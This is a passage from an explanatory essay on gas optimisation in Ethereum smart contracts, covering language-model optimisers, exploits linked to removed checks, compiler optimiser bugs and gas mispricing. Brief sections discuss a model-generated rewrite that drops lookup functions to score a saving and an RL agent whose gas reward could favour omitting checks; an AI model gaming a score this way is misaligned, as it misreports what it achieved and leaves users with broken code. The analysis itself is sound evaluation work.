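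It still can't catch the stale prices, however many calls it makes, because each sequence calls a single function repeatedly. A call that uses the prices therefore never follows a call that should have changed them. It would also miss a deleted owner check. The test program deploys both contracts and so becomes their owner, which lets it test functions reserved for the owner but means that no other account ever calls them.

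The method in *Towards Automated Smart Contract Generation* (2025) identifies which other functions and variables a changed function can affect and fuzzes those too, so it may find the stale prices. It then treats a pass as confirmation that the function is correct, which is too strong a conclusion from any finite set of tests. Salzano and colleagues more carefully call their matching functions "plausibly equivalent". Solvers and machine-checked proofs can cover every input, but they have drawbacks that a later section describes.

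### What gas optimisers offer as evidence

GasAgent, the system of four cooperating agents, tests its rewrites more thoroughly than some rival systems. It first runs Slither, which scans source code for known kinds of bug without executing it. This helps catch common mistakes, but breaking a rule specific to one contract, such as "the new amount must differ from the old one", isn't a known kind of bug. GasAgent then generates tests that compare the rewrite with the original, using at most five combinations of parameters and 100 fuzzing runs per function by default. A difference that affects 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of going undetected in 100 random runs.

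Zheng and colleagues describe these checks as a basic implementation that others could strengthen. With the checks in place, GasAgent saved an average of 9.97% of gas across 100 real contracts. It improved 82 of them, left seven unchanged, and kept the original version of the other 11 because the rewrite would have used more gas. This is good evidence that the rewritten contracts were cheaper to deploy, but much weaker evidence that they behaved the same. Zheng and colleagues didn't score the gas used by calls, but they expect it to follow a similar trend.

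Scoring deployment gas also rewards deleting rarely called functions, such as an emergency withdrawal. If the score counted only the gas used by calls, deleting such a function would save almost nothing.

One of the new patterns that GasAgent found shows how omission can slip into a saving. The original code keeps two public tables, one recording which addresses are administrators and the other which addresses may create tokens. The cheaper version packs both facts into a single private table:

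```solidity
// before
mapping(address => bool) public isAdmin;
mapping(address => bool) public isMinter;

// after
mapping(address => uint256) private _roles;
```

Packing the roles together can save storage when one address has several roles. But Solidity automatically creates a function that lets anyone look up an entry in a public table, and it doesn't do this for a private one. Unless the developer writes replacements, calls to `isAdmin` from a website or another contract will fail.

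Zheng and colleagues report a saving of 96,516 gas, which is the cost of deploying about 447 bytes of code, and attribute part of it to having one fewer lookup function. However, the printed code omits both lookup functions, so some of the saving comes from leaving out behaviour.

A test that called `isAdmin` on both versions would detect the change. But Zheng and colleagues list "structural tolerance" among the features of their tests, and tests that tolerate a changed interface could let the edit through. The edit is a real saving if nobody uses the lookups, but it breaks any other contract that depends on them. This is the closest thing in the study to gaming, but it isn't a demonstrated case, because nothing shows that anyone needed the missing functions.

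Another of GasAgent's patterns avoids the problem by moving values that never change, such as a launch time, from storage into the bytecode, as with the shop owner's address. The lookup functions stay, and the example saves 36,084 gas at deployment. The contract loses no functionality as long as no other function needs to change those values.

RAGas, which looks up known wasteful patterns and has language models fix them, reports a slightly larger average saving of 11.2%. This result comes from 300 contracts that GPT-4o wrote to contain the patterns RAGas looks for. Wang and colleagues say in their summary that they tested deployed contracts, and they did collect 300, but they give no results for those. The 11.2% shows that RAGas can remove known kinds of waste, but it probably overstates what a typical developer would save.

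Some of that saving carries little risk that code was left out. Two of RAGas's twelve patterns concern compiler settings, and correcting the setting for how often the code will run saved more than 12%. This change leaves the source code as it was, so it relies only on the compiler working correctly. Rewrites of storage and loops, however, could omit a line.

Wang and colleagues offer very little evidence that the rewritten contracts still do everything the originals did. On average, 99.3% of them compiled, but the shop contract also compiles without its guard. People checked RAGas's recommendations by hand against the patterns known to be in each contract, which shows only whether it found the right waste. The paper says that the rewrites preserve behaviour, but it describes no test that ran the old and new versions and compared the results, and it leaves formal verification to future work.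 Nobody has measured whether RAGas breaks contracts.

The evidence is weaker still for the gas task in the GiAnt corpus, a collection of findings from professional audits. *On the Shoulders of Giants* had four language models rewrite 386 pieces of wasteful code. The rewrites' similarity to the experts' solutions averaged 0.72 to 0.74. GPT-4o, which was both the judge and one of the four models tested, gave average marks of 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. The study reports no gas measurements or test runs for the rewrites, so its results don't show that they save gas or that they behave like the original code.

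Salzano and colleagues' figures suggest that a function's similarity to the original is little guarantee that its calls will match. Without examples, GPT-4o's functions scored highest on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the originals but had the lowest share of matching calls. Similarity still has some value, since giving DeepSeek examples raised its similarity from 0.64 to 0.80 and doubled its matching calls, though more than half of the calls still didn't match.

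Ruan and colleagues went further than any of these. They fuzzed the original and rewritten contracts to check that certain properties always held, and found no violations. This is a weaker test than comparing all behaviour, but two experienced reviewers also read both versions and judged that more than 95% of the rewrites kept their original function. Most of the rest had small deviations, such as altered error messages, that the fuzzing had missed.

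Ruan and colleagues also describe an attempt to save gas that introduced an error. A contract multiplied a gas limit by 64 and divided the result by 63. Multiplying by 64 is the same as shifting a binary number six places to the left, which uses less gas, so the model wrote `<< 6 / 63`. Without brackets around the shift, Solidity does the division first, so this shifts by 6/63 of a place instead of dividing the shifted number by 63. They acknowledge that their checks can't guarantee full equivalence.

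In all these systems the language model is instructed through a prompt, and gas affects the outcome only when somebody measures the finished code. Training a model directly on gas puts much more pressure on whatever the score leaves out. *Curriculum-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Synthesizing Gas-Efficient Financial Derivatives Contracts* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning agent that assembles contracts from code snippets. The agent is rewarded first for code that compiles, then for low gas, both at deployment and in the average function, with a penalty if the code stops compiling. The paper doesn't report these rewards as a source of gaming, but they clearly could be. A function with a missing check compiles and uses less gas than a complete one, so the agent gets a higher reward for leaving the check out unless the choice of snippets or a separate test prevents it.

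## Savings that weaken security or make code harder to check

Language models usually drop safeguards by accident. Human developers also remove them on purpose because they believe the contract doesn't need them, and they are often right. *An Empirical Study of Gas Optimization Practices in Solidity Smart Contracts* (Salzano, Martino and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 code changes that developers had labelled as gas savings in open-source projects, and found 718 separate savings in them. Many of these, such as simplifying a condition or reusing a result, have no drawback, but each technique in this table can remove a protection.

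| Technique | Typical saving | Protection given up | Safe when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arithmetic | 16 gas or more per operation | The call stops if a result doesn't fit | Something else already limits the result |
| Narrower number types | 22,100 gas when two new values share a slot | Room for very large values | The code rejects values that are too large |
| Keeping a copy of a stored value | About 100 gas per repeated read | The value is always current | Nothing can change the original before the last use |
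| Inline assembly | From nothing to about 10,000 gas | Solidity's checks on types, array limits and errors | The programmer has replaced every check that matters |
| Removing a set-up or access check | About 20 gas, or 2,122 if it reads a new slot | Refusal of the wrong caller or a second set-up | Another check refuses the same calls |

When a contract that uses one of these techniques loses money in an attack, it is fairer to ask whether the attack would still have worked with the protection in place than to assume the technique was to blame, as people tend to do.

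### Unchecked arithmetic

Switching off overflow checks accounts for 48 of the 718 savings. Developers often do it for a loop counter, which the loop's condition already keeps from overflowing. The developer haruxe (2022), in *Solidity Gas Optimizations, The Innovative & Dangerous*, puts the saving at 25 to 80 gas, a figure that includes the saving from a lower-gas way of adding 1. Since version 0.8.22, Solidity's compiler has automatically left out the check on simple loop counters, so switching it off by hand now saves little gas.

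The yETH exploit involved numbers with no such limit. On 30 November 2025 an attacker took about $9 million from two pools. One, run by Yearn Finance, held eight kinds of staked ether, which is ether that its owners have locked up to earn rewards. Depositors received shares in this pool as a token called yETH. In the other pool, traders could swap yETH for ordinary ether. The security firm BlockSec, in *#5 Yearn Finance Incident*, replayed the attack step by step. After a deposit, the Yearn pool's contract worked out how many tokens should exist by repeating two calculations until the answer settled:

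$$D' = \frac{A\sigma - D\pi}{A-1}, \qquad \pi' = \pi\left(\frac{D'}{D}\right)^{8}$$

Here $D$ is the current estimate of the number of tokens and $D'$ is the next estimate. $\sigma$ is the total value of the pool, $A$ is a fixed setting of about 450, and $\pi$ is a term that equals 1 when the pool is balanced. The contract did these calculations with functions that skip the usual overflow checks.

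The attacker first made the pool very lopsided and then deposited a large amount. Between two rounds of the calculation, the estimate fell by a factor of about 570. The contract multiplied $\pi$ by that ratio eight times, once per asset, and rounded down each time to a whole number of its smallest units, which left $\pi$ at zero. The formula then valued the lopsided pool as if it were balanced, so the contract issued too many tokens for the deposit. When the contract later corrected the total, it destroyed tokens that belonged to Yearn and left the attacker's alone. The attacker did this three times and took about $8.1 million.

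By then the attacker had also reduced the supply of tokens to zero, which reopened a part of the code meant only for the pool's first deposit. A deposit of 16 of the smallest units made $A\sigma$ about 7,200 and $D\pi$ about 14,600. $A\sigma - D\pi$ was therefore negative, and the unchecked 256-bit subtraction turned it into an enormous positive number. The contract issued about $2.35 \times 10^{56}$ of the token's smallest units, which the attacker used to take another $0.9 million from the trading pool.

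A checked subtraction would have stopped this last step. Each check uses about 16 gas and the calculation is limited to 256 rounds, so this would have added at most about 4,100 gas to a deposit. But it wouldn't have prevented the $8.1 million loss, because checked division also rounds down. BlockSec classes both faults as unsafe arithmetic, but only about a tenth of the loss depended on a missing overflow check. Preventing the rest required a check that the contract had never had, such as one that rejects a $\pi$ of zero.

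Another weakness behind the attack, according to QED Audit's *Yearn Finance Exploit Analysis (Nov'25)* (2025), was that the contract enforced its limits on imbalance only for the assets in a deposit. By depositing five of the eight assets, the attacker could push the other three outside their limits. Skipping the checks on those three saves gas, but nothing shows that the developers left them out for that reason.

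The trading platform Cetus, which suffered a loss in 2025, ran on the Sui blockchain, and its developers wrote it in Move, not Solidity. Its code contained an overflow check, but the check used the wrong limit. Some websites wrongly blame the loss on gas-saving Solidity code.

### Narrower number types

A standard Solidity number has 256 bits and fills a whole storage slot. Two 128-bit numbers fit into one slot, so storing a new pair uses 22,100 gas instead of 44,200. Most quantities fit into 128 bits. But when a programmer converts a larger number to a narrower type, Solidity discards the bits that don't fit without raising an error, even in versions that check additions for overflow.

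Alkimiya, a market for trading blockchain fees, lost about $95,500 this way on 28 March 2025. Verichains' *Alkimiya Hack Analysis* traces the loss to a single conversion:

1. The attacker put up collateral and asked for $2^{128} + 1$ shares.
2. The contract issued all of them, but recorded the total as a 128-bit number. The largest such number is $2^{128} - 1$, so the recorded total wrapped round to 1.
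3. The attacker moved $2^{128} - 1$ shares to another address and kept 2.
4. The contract divided the 2 shares by the recorded total of 1, and paid out twice the collateral.

The attack would have failed if the total had used a full-width type. Alkimiya could also have kept the narrow type and rejected any number too large for it, a check that takes about 20 gas. Verichains doesn't say how much gas the narrow type saved, but it calls the saving insignificant compared with the loss. It also says that several audits missed the flaw.

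Auditors found a similar flaw in Seaport, the trading contract of the marketplace OpenSea, during a public audit contest. Seaport lets buyers fill an order in parts and stores the filled fraction as two 120-bit numbers. haruxe recounts that a buyer could choose fractions that made both stored numbers wrap round to zero. Seaport treats an order with a zero denominator as unfilled, so the buyer could fill it again and take more tokens than the owner had offered.

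### Packed and cached storage

Packing several values into one storage slot is safe if each fits in the space allotted to it and the code that changes one doesn't change the others. Packing saves the most gas when a contract writes the values together.

Caching, or keeping a temporary copy of a stored value, accounts for 58 of the savings that Salzano and colleagues counted, compared with 15 for packing. It is risky when the stored value can change while the contract is still using the copy. Suppose a customer with a balance of 10 withdraws 4. The contract copies the balance, sends the money, and then stores 10 − 4 = 6. If the customer is itself a contract, it can react to the payment by withdrawing another 4 before the first withdrawal has finished. Both withdrawals start from 10 and store 6, so the customer has received 8 and still has a balance of 6. Reading the balance again after the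 payment would have left the correct balance of 2, but used another 100 gas. Storing the new balance before sending the money avoids the problem without the extra read.

In *The $9M yETH Exploit*, Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of the security company Check Point blame the exploit on a flaw in how the yETH pool cached calculated balances. Infosecurity Magazine's *Yearn Finance yETH Pool Hit by $9M Exploit* reports that the pool stored these balances to reduce gas and did not clear them when the supply fell to zero.

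BlockSec's figures don't support this explanation. The pool's total value after the last deposit was 16 units, the same as the deposit, so it included no old balances. In its post-mortem, quoted in The Defiant's *Yearn Finance Suffers $9 Million Exploit*, Yearn attributes the exploit to a "low-level numerical bug" and a "high-level invariant-management issue". BlockSec lists the post-mortem's five root causes, and leftover cached balances aren't among them. The exploit is therefore poor evidence that caching is dangerous.

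### Removed checks

In 63 of the 718 savings, developers added a check or moved one earlier so that a call bound to fail would stop before its expensive steps. They removed checks less often. In 14 cases they dropped a call that checked a condition in another contract, because the next step would fail anyway if the condition wasn't met. In another 10 they attempted the operation without checking first and relied on the EVM to revert it if it failed. Removing checks makes successful calls cheaper, but a user whose call fails may not find out why.

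A check can be redundant when somebody removes it and become necessary later. Arbitrum is a network that handles transactions away from Ethereum's main chain to make them cheaper, and users send ether to it through a contract called the inbox. The inbox's `initialize` function sets the address that receives the deposits. Stored flags prevent anyone from running this function a second time, and an older version also had this line:

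```solidity
if (address(bridge) != address(0)) revert AlreadyInit();
```

The line cancels the call if the inbox already has a receiving address. haruxe calls the line moot, which was true while the flags were in place. But an upgrade function then wiped the first three storage slots, including the flags, and restored the address but not the flags. Without the line, anyone could now call `initialize` and redirect the deposits.

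A bug hunter known as 0xriptide found the flaw in 2022, and Arbitrum fixed it before anyone lost money. The Block's *Arbitrum announces 400 ETH bug bounty payout* reports a reward of 400 ether, then about $520,000. The deposits at risk were much larger. Blockworks' *Arbitrum Saved From Major ETH Loss by White Hat Hacker* reports typical deposits of 1,000 to 5,000 ether a day and a largest single deposit of 168,000 ether, about $250 million.

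The reason for removing the line is less certain. According to the news site cryptonewz (2022), 0xriptide said that Arbitrum removed it to make transactions cheaper, while haruxe says only that this was presumably the reason. The saving would have been tiny, because the line runs only during set-up and reads a slot that the function is about to write anyway. Removing it saves about 20 gas once, plus a few thousand at deployment, and nothing on deposits. If Arbitrum had kept the line, the upgrade would still have wiped the flags, but nobody could have exploited the mistake.

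Contracts usually compare each request with a list of their functions. The security firm Zellic examined a trading bot whose contract skipped these comparisons, clearly to save gas. It read a position in its own code from the first two bytes of the request and jumped straight there. The caller could therefore choose any permitted landing point, including one just after a check that the caller was the owner. From there, the caller could make the contract send any instruction to any other contract. Zellic showed in a simulation that a stranger could take all the bot's tokens this way, which would have been impossible with an ordinary list of functions. The contract held only $14 worth of the token used in the test, and Zellic didn't take it.

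### When using less gas makes a contract safer

A transaction that runs out of gas fails, and some contracts need more gas as they gain users. Suppose a contract pays a dividend by updating one storage slot for every member, at 5,000 gas each. Since December 2025, Ethereum has limited a single transaction to 16,777,216 gas. With more than about 3,300 members, the payment can't go through, and the money may be stuck. Packing two members into each slot nearly doubles the number of members the contract can pay, while letting each member collect the dividend separately removes the cap on members.

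Salzano and colleagues found 25 changes that adapted contracts to limits of this kind, for example by splitting a long loop across several transactions. They also point out that attackers can make a contract exceed its gas limit by choosing inputs that trigger code that uses a lot of gas. In these cases the gas saving is a security fix, although a score based on a short list of members would show only a small improvement.

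### Inline assembly and the work of auditors

Inline assembly, which lets a programmer write low-level instructions inside a Solidity program, is common in deployed contracts. *A Study of Inline Assembly in Solidity Smart Contracts* (Chaliasos, Gervais and Livshits) found it in 23% of 6.8 million contracts deployed up to March 2022, but most of those contracts were copies of each other. *Large-Scale Empirical Study of Inline Assembly on 7.6 Million Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Liao, Song and colleagues) counted identical bytecode only once and found inline assembly in 11.9% of contracts deployed before March 2020.

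Solidity normally checks that a program uses each type of value correctly and stays within array bounds. Inline assembly bypasses these checks. *Attack-Centric by Design* (2025), a classification of contract vulnerabilities, includes an example in which carelessly written assembly lets a caller write to any storage slot, including the one that records the owner.

Liao and colleagues measured the savings by writing pairs of contracts, one in plain Solidity and one with assembly. These are the results for the newest compiler they tested, from 2021:

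| What the assembly does | Gas saved in the test |
|---|---|
| Copies 32 bytes out of a longer text | 10,617 |
| Reads an array without checking its limits | 205 |
| Converts between types | 124 |
| Calls another contract | 84 |
| Shifts the bits of a number | 0 |

Skipping the array bounds check is safe when a loop already stops at the end of the array, and Liao and colleagues found 387 contracts in which the check was redundant. Since version 0.5.5, the compiler has produced the lower-gas instruction for shifting bits by itself, so using assembly for it saves no gas. Still, 112 contracts built with later versions used assembly for it, which made them harder to read.

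In some contracts the saving is large enough to justify the extra risk. Bachini's *3 Examples Of How To Use Assembly In Solidity* repeats OpenSea's estimate that assembly in Seaport cut users' gas fees by 35%, or about $460 million a year. A saving close to that would pay for extensive auditing.

The evidence that assembly makes auditing harder is mostly indirect. In a survey of 122 practitioners by Liao and colleagues, 64% said assembly was harder to write than Solidity, but about half would still choose it if it saved gas. Chaliasos and colleagues note that source-code scanners such as Slither only partly understand assembly and usually just print a warning. Salzano and colleagues conclude that assembly makes code less readable and complicates audits, though they found it in only a small fraction of the files they examined. None of these studies compared how many bugs auditors missed in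 the same contract with and without assembly.

Code can be obscure without using assembly. In the Underhanded Solidity Contest, entrants hide a flaw in code that looks harmless. *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022* (Heintel, 2022) describes Michael Zhu's third-place entry, which disguised its flaw as an optimisation. A bid on a digital collectible involves the collectible's address and the currency's address. Zhu combined the two into a single key with XOR, an operation on bits, and wrote in a comment that different pairs of addresses would practically never produce the same key.

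But XOR gives the same result in either order, so swapping the two addresses produces the same key. A dishonest seller could accept a bid with the addresses swapped, and the contract would take a collectible from the bidder instead of the payment. Storing the addresses separately would have removed the flaw. The judges thought a reader might spot the flaw fairly easily.

### Compilers that remove too much

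A developer can write every necessary check and still lose one, because the compiler also removes code to save gas. Fuel is a separate blockchain with its own language, Sway, in which a subtraction cancels the call if the result would be negative. In July 2024 a bug hunter reported that Sway's optimiser ignored this effect. LonelySloth (2024), in *Attackathon _ Fuel Network 33045*, demonstrates the problem with a small vault. Before a withdrawal, the vault calls a helper function that, in shortened form, does this:

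```rust
let new_balance = old_balance - amount; // cancels if amount is too large
if should_log { log(new_balance); }
```

The withdrawal function does not request a log entry, so nothing uses `new_balance`. The optimiser therefore deleted the subtraction that computes it as dead code, along with the only check on the amount. The vault then subtracted the amount again to update the balance, but the vault's programmer had switched off overflow checks for that line, believing the first subtraction had already tested the amount. In the demonstration, a user deposits 100 and withdraws 1,000,000.

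The withdrawal was possible only because two savings coincided, one by the compiler and one by the programmer. The fault is also hard to find by testing, because it appears only in the optimised version and Sway's ordinary tests run the unoptimised one. Editing a different function can also introduce or remove the fault. If another function in the vault does ask for a log entry, the optimiser keeps the subtraction, so deleting that apparently unused function makes the vault unsafe. The report has a severity rating of low, and nobody lost money because the vault is an invented example. LonelySloth notes that Solidity avoids this fault because it builds its overflow checks out of explicit instructions to cancel the call, which the optimiser must keep.

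Solidity's optimiser has had other faults. Version 0.8.13 introduced a step that removes unnecessary writes to storage and memory. If a program writes to a slot twice and nothing reads the slot in between, the first write is normally useless. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (Shastry, 2026) describes a case where this step removed a write that was needed. In it, a function writes 1 to a slot and then calls a second function, which either returns as usual or successfully ends the whole transaction. When a program called the first function twice, the optimiser removed the first write because the second seemed to make it unnecessary. But if the transaction ended during the first call, the second write never happened, and the slot stayed empty.

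The official alert, Solidity's *storage write removal before conditional termination* (2022), rated the bug's severity medium to high. Version 0.8.17 fixed it on 8 September 2022, three days after it was discovered. That June, Solidity's *Optimizer Bug Regarding Memory Side Effects of Inline Assembly* (2022) had reported that the same optimiser step could delete memory writes that a program still needed.

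Shastry, who works at the Ethereum Foundation, found the storage bug with a program that generates random contracts, compiles each one with and without optimisation, and compares how the two versions behave. In more than three years, this method and a similar comparison between Solidity's two code generators found 25 bugs that made the compiler produce wrong code, 17 of them in the optimisers. The most common cause was an optimisation that was right for most programs but lacked a check for the exceptions.

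One optimiser rule was wrong even though a solver had proved its arithmetic correct. It replaced a multiplication with a bit shift, which uses less gas. The shift gives the same answer for any two numbers, but the optimised code evaluates them in a different order. In Shastry's example, one number comes from a function that changes a stored value and the other from a function that reads it, so the original code returns 8 and the optimised code returns 2.

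Half of the bugs that Shastry could date had been in the compiler's code for at least 134 days, one of them for about six years and another for about seven. Only eight of the 25 bugs reached a released version and were serious enough there for a public alert. None of the eight was rated high or critical, mainly because typical contracts seldom contain the patterns that trigger them. For most developers, the optimiser is therefore a safer way to save gas than removing checks by hand. Renting the computing power to find the bugs cost just under $15,000, or about $600 per bug.

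## Gas as an imperfect price for computing resources

Rewriting a contract to use less gas without changing what it does can lower its users' fees, but the nodes that run it may still need as much processor time, disk access and storage as before, or even more. This can happen because the amount of gas assigned to each operation is a fixed estimate of the work involved, and some of those estimates have been badly wrong.

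### The attacks of 2016

In September 2016 an attacker slowed Ethereum down with an opcode called EXTCODESIZE, which looks up the length of another contract's code. Each lookup used only 20 gas, but a node had to fetch the answer from disk. The first alert, Wilcke's *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack* (2016), reported roughly 50,000 lookups per block, only about 1 million gas in total. *Transaction spam attack* (2016), published the same day by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, reported that such blocks took up to 20 to 60 seconds to check. The network kept running but produced blocks at a third to a half of the usual rate.

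A second attack used the opcode SUICIDE, since renamed SELFDESTRUCT, which closed a contract and sent any remaining ether to an address the caller chose. The opcode used no gas, even when the address was new and every node had to create an account for it, so the attacker could fill the nodes' memory at almost no cost.

Developers patched the node software, but Swende (2016), in *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*, wrote that the attacks had shown that prices needed to change too. An Ethereum Improvement Proposal (EIP) is a numbered document that describes a change to the protocol. *EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) raised the price of EXTCODESIZE from 20 gas to 700. At that price, 50,000 lookups would use 35 million gas, more than six times the proposal's recommended block limit of 5.5 million. The proposal also raised the price of SELFDESTRUCT from zero to 5,000 gas,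 plus 25,000 if the operation created an account.

The new prices took effect in October 2016. CoinDesk's *Ethereum Forks But Blockchain Attacks Keep On Coming* reports that the attacker then switched to other weaknesses, which developers had planned to fix in a second upgrade.

### Slow programs that use little gas

In *Broken Metre*, Perez and Livshits (2020) checked how closely gas matched the resources that contracts used. They modified a client, the software a node runs, to time every contract and opcode, and then replayed old transactions on an ordinary cloud computer. They compared about two weeks of blocks from before EIP-150 with two weeks from after it. The correlation between gas and newly filled storage rose from 0.78 to 0.91, but the correlation between gas and running time stayed at about 0.5. They describe processor time as seemingly uncorrelated with gas, which is too strong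 for a figure of 0.5, although gas was a much better guide to storage than to time.

Even simple arithmetic had inconsistent prices:

| Opcode | Gas | Average time (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 3 | 82 |
| Multiply | 5 | 97 |
| Divide | 5 | 476 |
| Raise to a power | about 51 | 288 |

These prices could mislead an optimiser. To divide a number by 1,000, a program can raise 10 to the third power and divide once, which uses about 56 gas and takes 764 nanoseconds on these figures. Dividing by 10 three times always gives the same answer and uses 15 gas, but it takes 1,429 nanoseconds. The rewrite is correct and saves 73% of the gas, yet it nearly doubles the processor time. (The gas figures leave out the steps that put numbers on the stack, and a good compiler would work out 1,000 in advance.)

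Operations that read from disk are even harder to price, because the time they take depends on whether the node has fetched the same data recently. Large test contracts ran 24 to 33 times faster when the operating system still had their data in memory, so no single price can fit both cases.

To find out how bad the mismatch could get, Perez and Livshits used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding:

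1. Generate random programs of about 4,000 opcodes, choosing more often the opcodes that had been slow for their gas.
2. Run each program and divide its gas by its running time.
3. Combine the programs that use the least gas per second. The algorithm cuts two programs at points where their stacks hold the same number of items, so that the swapped halves still run.
4. Replace a few opcodes at random and repeat from step 2.

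An average transaction on the same computer ran at about 20 million gas per second. The first generation of programs ran at 1.25 million. By generation 243, programs that used 9.9 million gas in total, nearly a full block, took 93 seconds, or about 107,000 gas per second, which is 187 times slower than average. Ethereum produced a block every 13 seconds at the time, so a node would have fallen seven blocks behind while checking a single block.

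Perez and Livshits tuned the programs on one client, but the two most popular clients needed 47 and 76 seconds for a similar amount of gas. They estimated that an attacker could keep ordinary nodes from catching up for about 74 cents a block. It is less clear how much of the network would have been affected, because a faster server cut the 47 seconds to 18 and nobody knew what hardware most nodes used.

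An attacker's use of such a search is a clear case of adversarial Goodhart. An ordinary gas optimiser minimises gas rather than gas per second, so its score doesn't specifically reward programs this slow, but it doesn't penalise their running time either.

These results are now out of date. Perez and Livshits reported the problem to the Ethereum Foundation in October 2019. The developers of geth, the most widely used client, had a faster way of looking up stored data, which cut geth's time from 76 seconds to 3.3 without changing gas prices. The Istanbul upgrade of December 2019 also raised some prices, as the security firm ChainSecurity describes. The Berlin upgrade of April 2021 introduced *EIP-2929*, which charges much more for the first access to an account or slot in a transaction than for later ones. Shortly after Berlin, ChainSecurity (2021) disclosed that attack blocks could still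 have taken more than 70 seconds on ordinary hardware under the pre-Berlin prices.

| Gas for a first access | Before October 2016 | After EIP-150 | After Istanbul | Since Berlin | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a contract's code | 20 | 700 | 700 | 2,600 | 3,100 |
| Balance of an account | 20 | 400 | 700 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| Contents of a storage slot | 50 | 200 | 800 | 2,100 | 2,100 |

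### Gas tokens

Ethereum also refunds some gas to the sender when a transaction clears a storage slot by setting it to zero. The refund was meant to stop contracts from leaving unwanted data on every node. But traders began filling slots with meaningless numbers so that they could collect the refund later, much as the people in the cobra story bred snakes for the bounty. A gas token was a tradable claim on one of these filled slots, or on a tiny contract that served the same purpose.

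Under the rules of 2020, filling a slot used 20,000 gas, clearing it used 5,000, and the refund was 15,000. The refund could not exceed half the gas that the transaction used. A trader could profit like this:

1. On a quiet day, when gas costs 10 gwei, the trader fills 12 slots. With the fixed charge for a transaction, this uses 261,000 gas and costs 0.0026 ether.
2. On a busy day, gas costs 200 gwei, and the trader needs to send a transaction that uses 300,000 gas. The trader makes it clear the 12 slots as well, which brings it to 360,000.
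3. The refund is 12 × 15,000 = 180,000 gas, exactly the maximum. The trader pays for the other 180,000, which costs 0.036 ether instead of 0.06.

After paying for the first step, the trader is about 0.021 ether better off. Filling a slot used 20,000 gas and clearing it gave back a net 10,000, so a trader profited whenever the gas price more than doubled between the two steps.

A gas score based on the busy day's transaction would show a 40% saving. But over the two days, the nodes carried out operations worth 621,000 gas instead of 300,000, and stored 12 useless numbers in the meantime.

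*EIP-3529* (Buterin and Swende, 2021), which took effect in August 2021, ended the profit by cutting the refund for clearing a slot to 4,800 gas and lowering the limit on refunds to a fifth of the gas used. The same busy-day transaction would then get back only 57,600 gas, so the trader would pay for 302,400, slightly more than without the trick. Clearing a slot uses at least 4,800 gas, so the refund can never exceed the charge.

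Buterin and Swende accept that gas tokens had one benefit, which was to move some demand from busy periods to quiet ones, but they object that traders were using Ethereum's permanent storage as a battery. CHI, a popular gas token that backed each unit with a tiny contract, peaked at about 3 million units around the end of 2020. An account takes up at least 120 bytes, so these contracts alone added 360 megabytes or more to every full node. Ethereum has since stopped existing contracts from deleting themselves, so any CHI contracts that were still unredeemed are now permanent.

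### Fusaka and Glamsterdam

Ethereum's latest upgrade, Fusaka, went live on 3 December 2025. It raised the gas limit per block, according to Cryptoast's *La prochaine mise à jour historique d'Ethereum sera Glamsterdam*. Through EIP-7883, it also raised the minimum price of modular exponentiation, a calculation used in cryptography, from 200 gas to 500.

After the block limit doubled from 30 million to 60 million gas, the amount of new permanent data more than tripled, from about 105 to 326 MiB a day. *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that permanent data took up about 390 GiB in January 2026, and that nodes start to slow down at around 650 GiB. Further increases in the limit would therefore be risky at today's prices.

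The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, contains many more price changes. *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025) lists them. According to CoinGape's *Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade Delayed as Developers Race to Fix Smart Contract Issues*, they could reach the main network in mid-January 2027 at the earliest.

| Operation | Gas in December 2026 | Gas under Glamsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Fill a new storage slot | 22,100 | 110,020 |
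| Change a slot already in use | 5,000 | 12,100 |
| Store one byte of deployed code | 200 | 1,530 |
| Call an existing contract without sending ether, before the contract does anything | 21,000 | 15,000 |

To set gas prices for reading and writing, *EIP-8038* (Silva, Ng and Dietrichs, 2025) used test blocks that repeat one operation many times and measured how the running time grew with the number of repeats. It converted time into gas at 75 million gas per second, so 10,000 gas corresponds to 133 microseconds. The slowest client usually determines the price for everyone, unless its developers can speed it up.

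The price of permanent storage comes from a target instead of a stopwatch. Silva, Perez and colleagues want new data to grow by no more than 120 GiB a year when the block limit is 150 million gas, and they assume that storage takes up half of that limit on average:

$$\frac{75{,}000{,}000 \text{ gas per block} \times 2{,}628{,}000 \text{ blocks per year}}{120 \text{ GiB per year}} \approx 1{,}530 \text{ gas per byte}$$

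In January 2026, Silva's *Compute operations to reprice in EIP-7904* (2026) listed the computing operations that should use more gas. The developers dropped the plan, leaving arithmetic at its current prices, after faster clients, which can run parts of a block in parallel, reached the target speed on every operation examined. This shows only that none of these operations is too slow for its price. Some may still be much faster than their prices suggest.

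### A saving that turns into a loss

An optimisation can stop being worthwhile when the gas schedule changes. The compiler described earlier copies a short routine into the places that use it, which saves 20 gas per call but adds 50 bytes of code. Those bytes currently add 10,800 gas at deployment. Under Glamsterdam they would add 50 × (1,530 + 16) = 77,300 gas, where 16 is the charge for each byte as transaction data.

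| | December 2026 prices | Glamsterdam prices |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gas at deployment | 10,800 | 77,300 |
| Calls needed to recover it | 540 | 3,865 |
| Net saving after 1,000 calls | 9,200 | −57,300 |

For a contract expected to receive 1,000 calls, the optimisation goes from a modest saving to a large loss, although the program and the work it does are the same. A compiler that still used the figure of 200 gas per byte would keep applying the optimisation to such contracts until somebody updated it. Contracts already on the chain were deployed at the old price, so they keep their saving.

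Some deployed contracts face a worse problem because their programmers wrote gas amounts into the code. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) describes a replay of past transactions at the new prices. Most were unaffected, and many of those that ran out of gas would succeed with a higher limit. A small group failed even with a higher limit, typically because one contract passes a fixed amount of gas to another when calling it. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum EIP-8037 to Boost Scalability Ahead of Glamsterdam Upgrade* cites a bridge between networks that allows 40,000 gas for one step, which may no longer be enough.

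### Costs that move to other people

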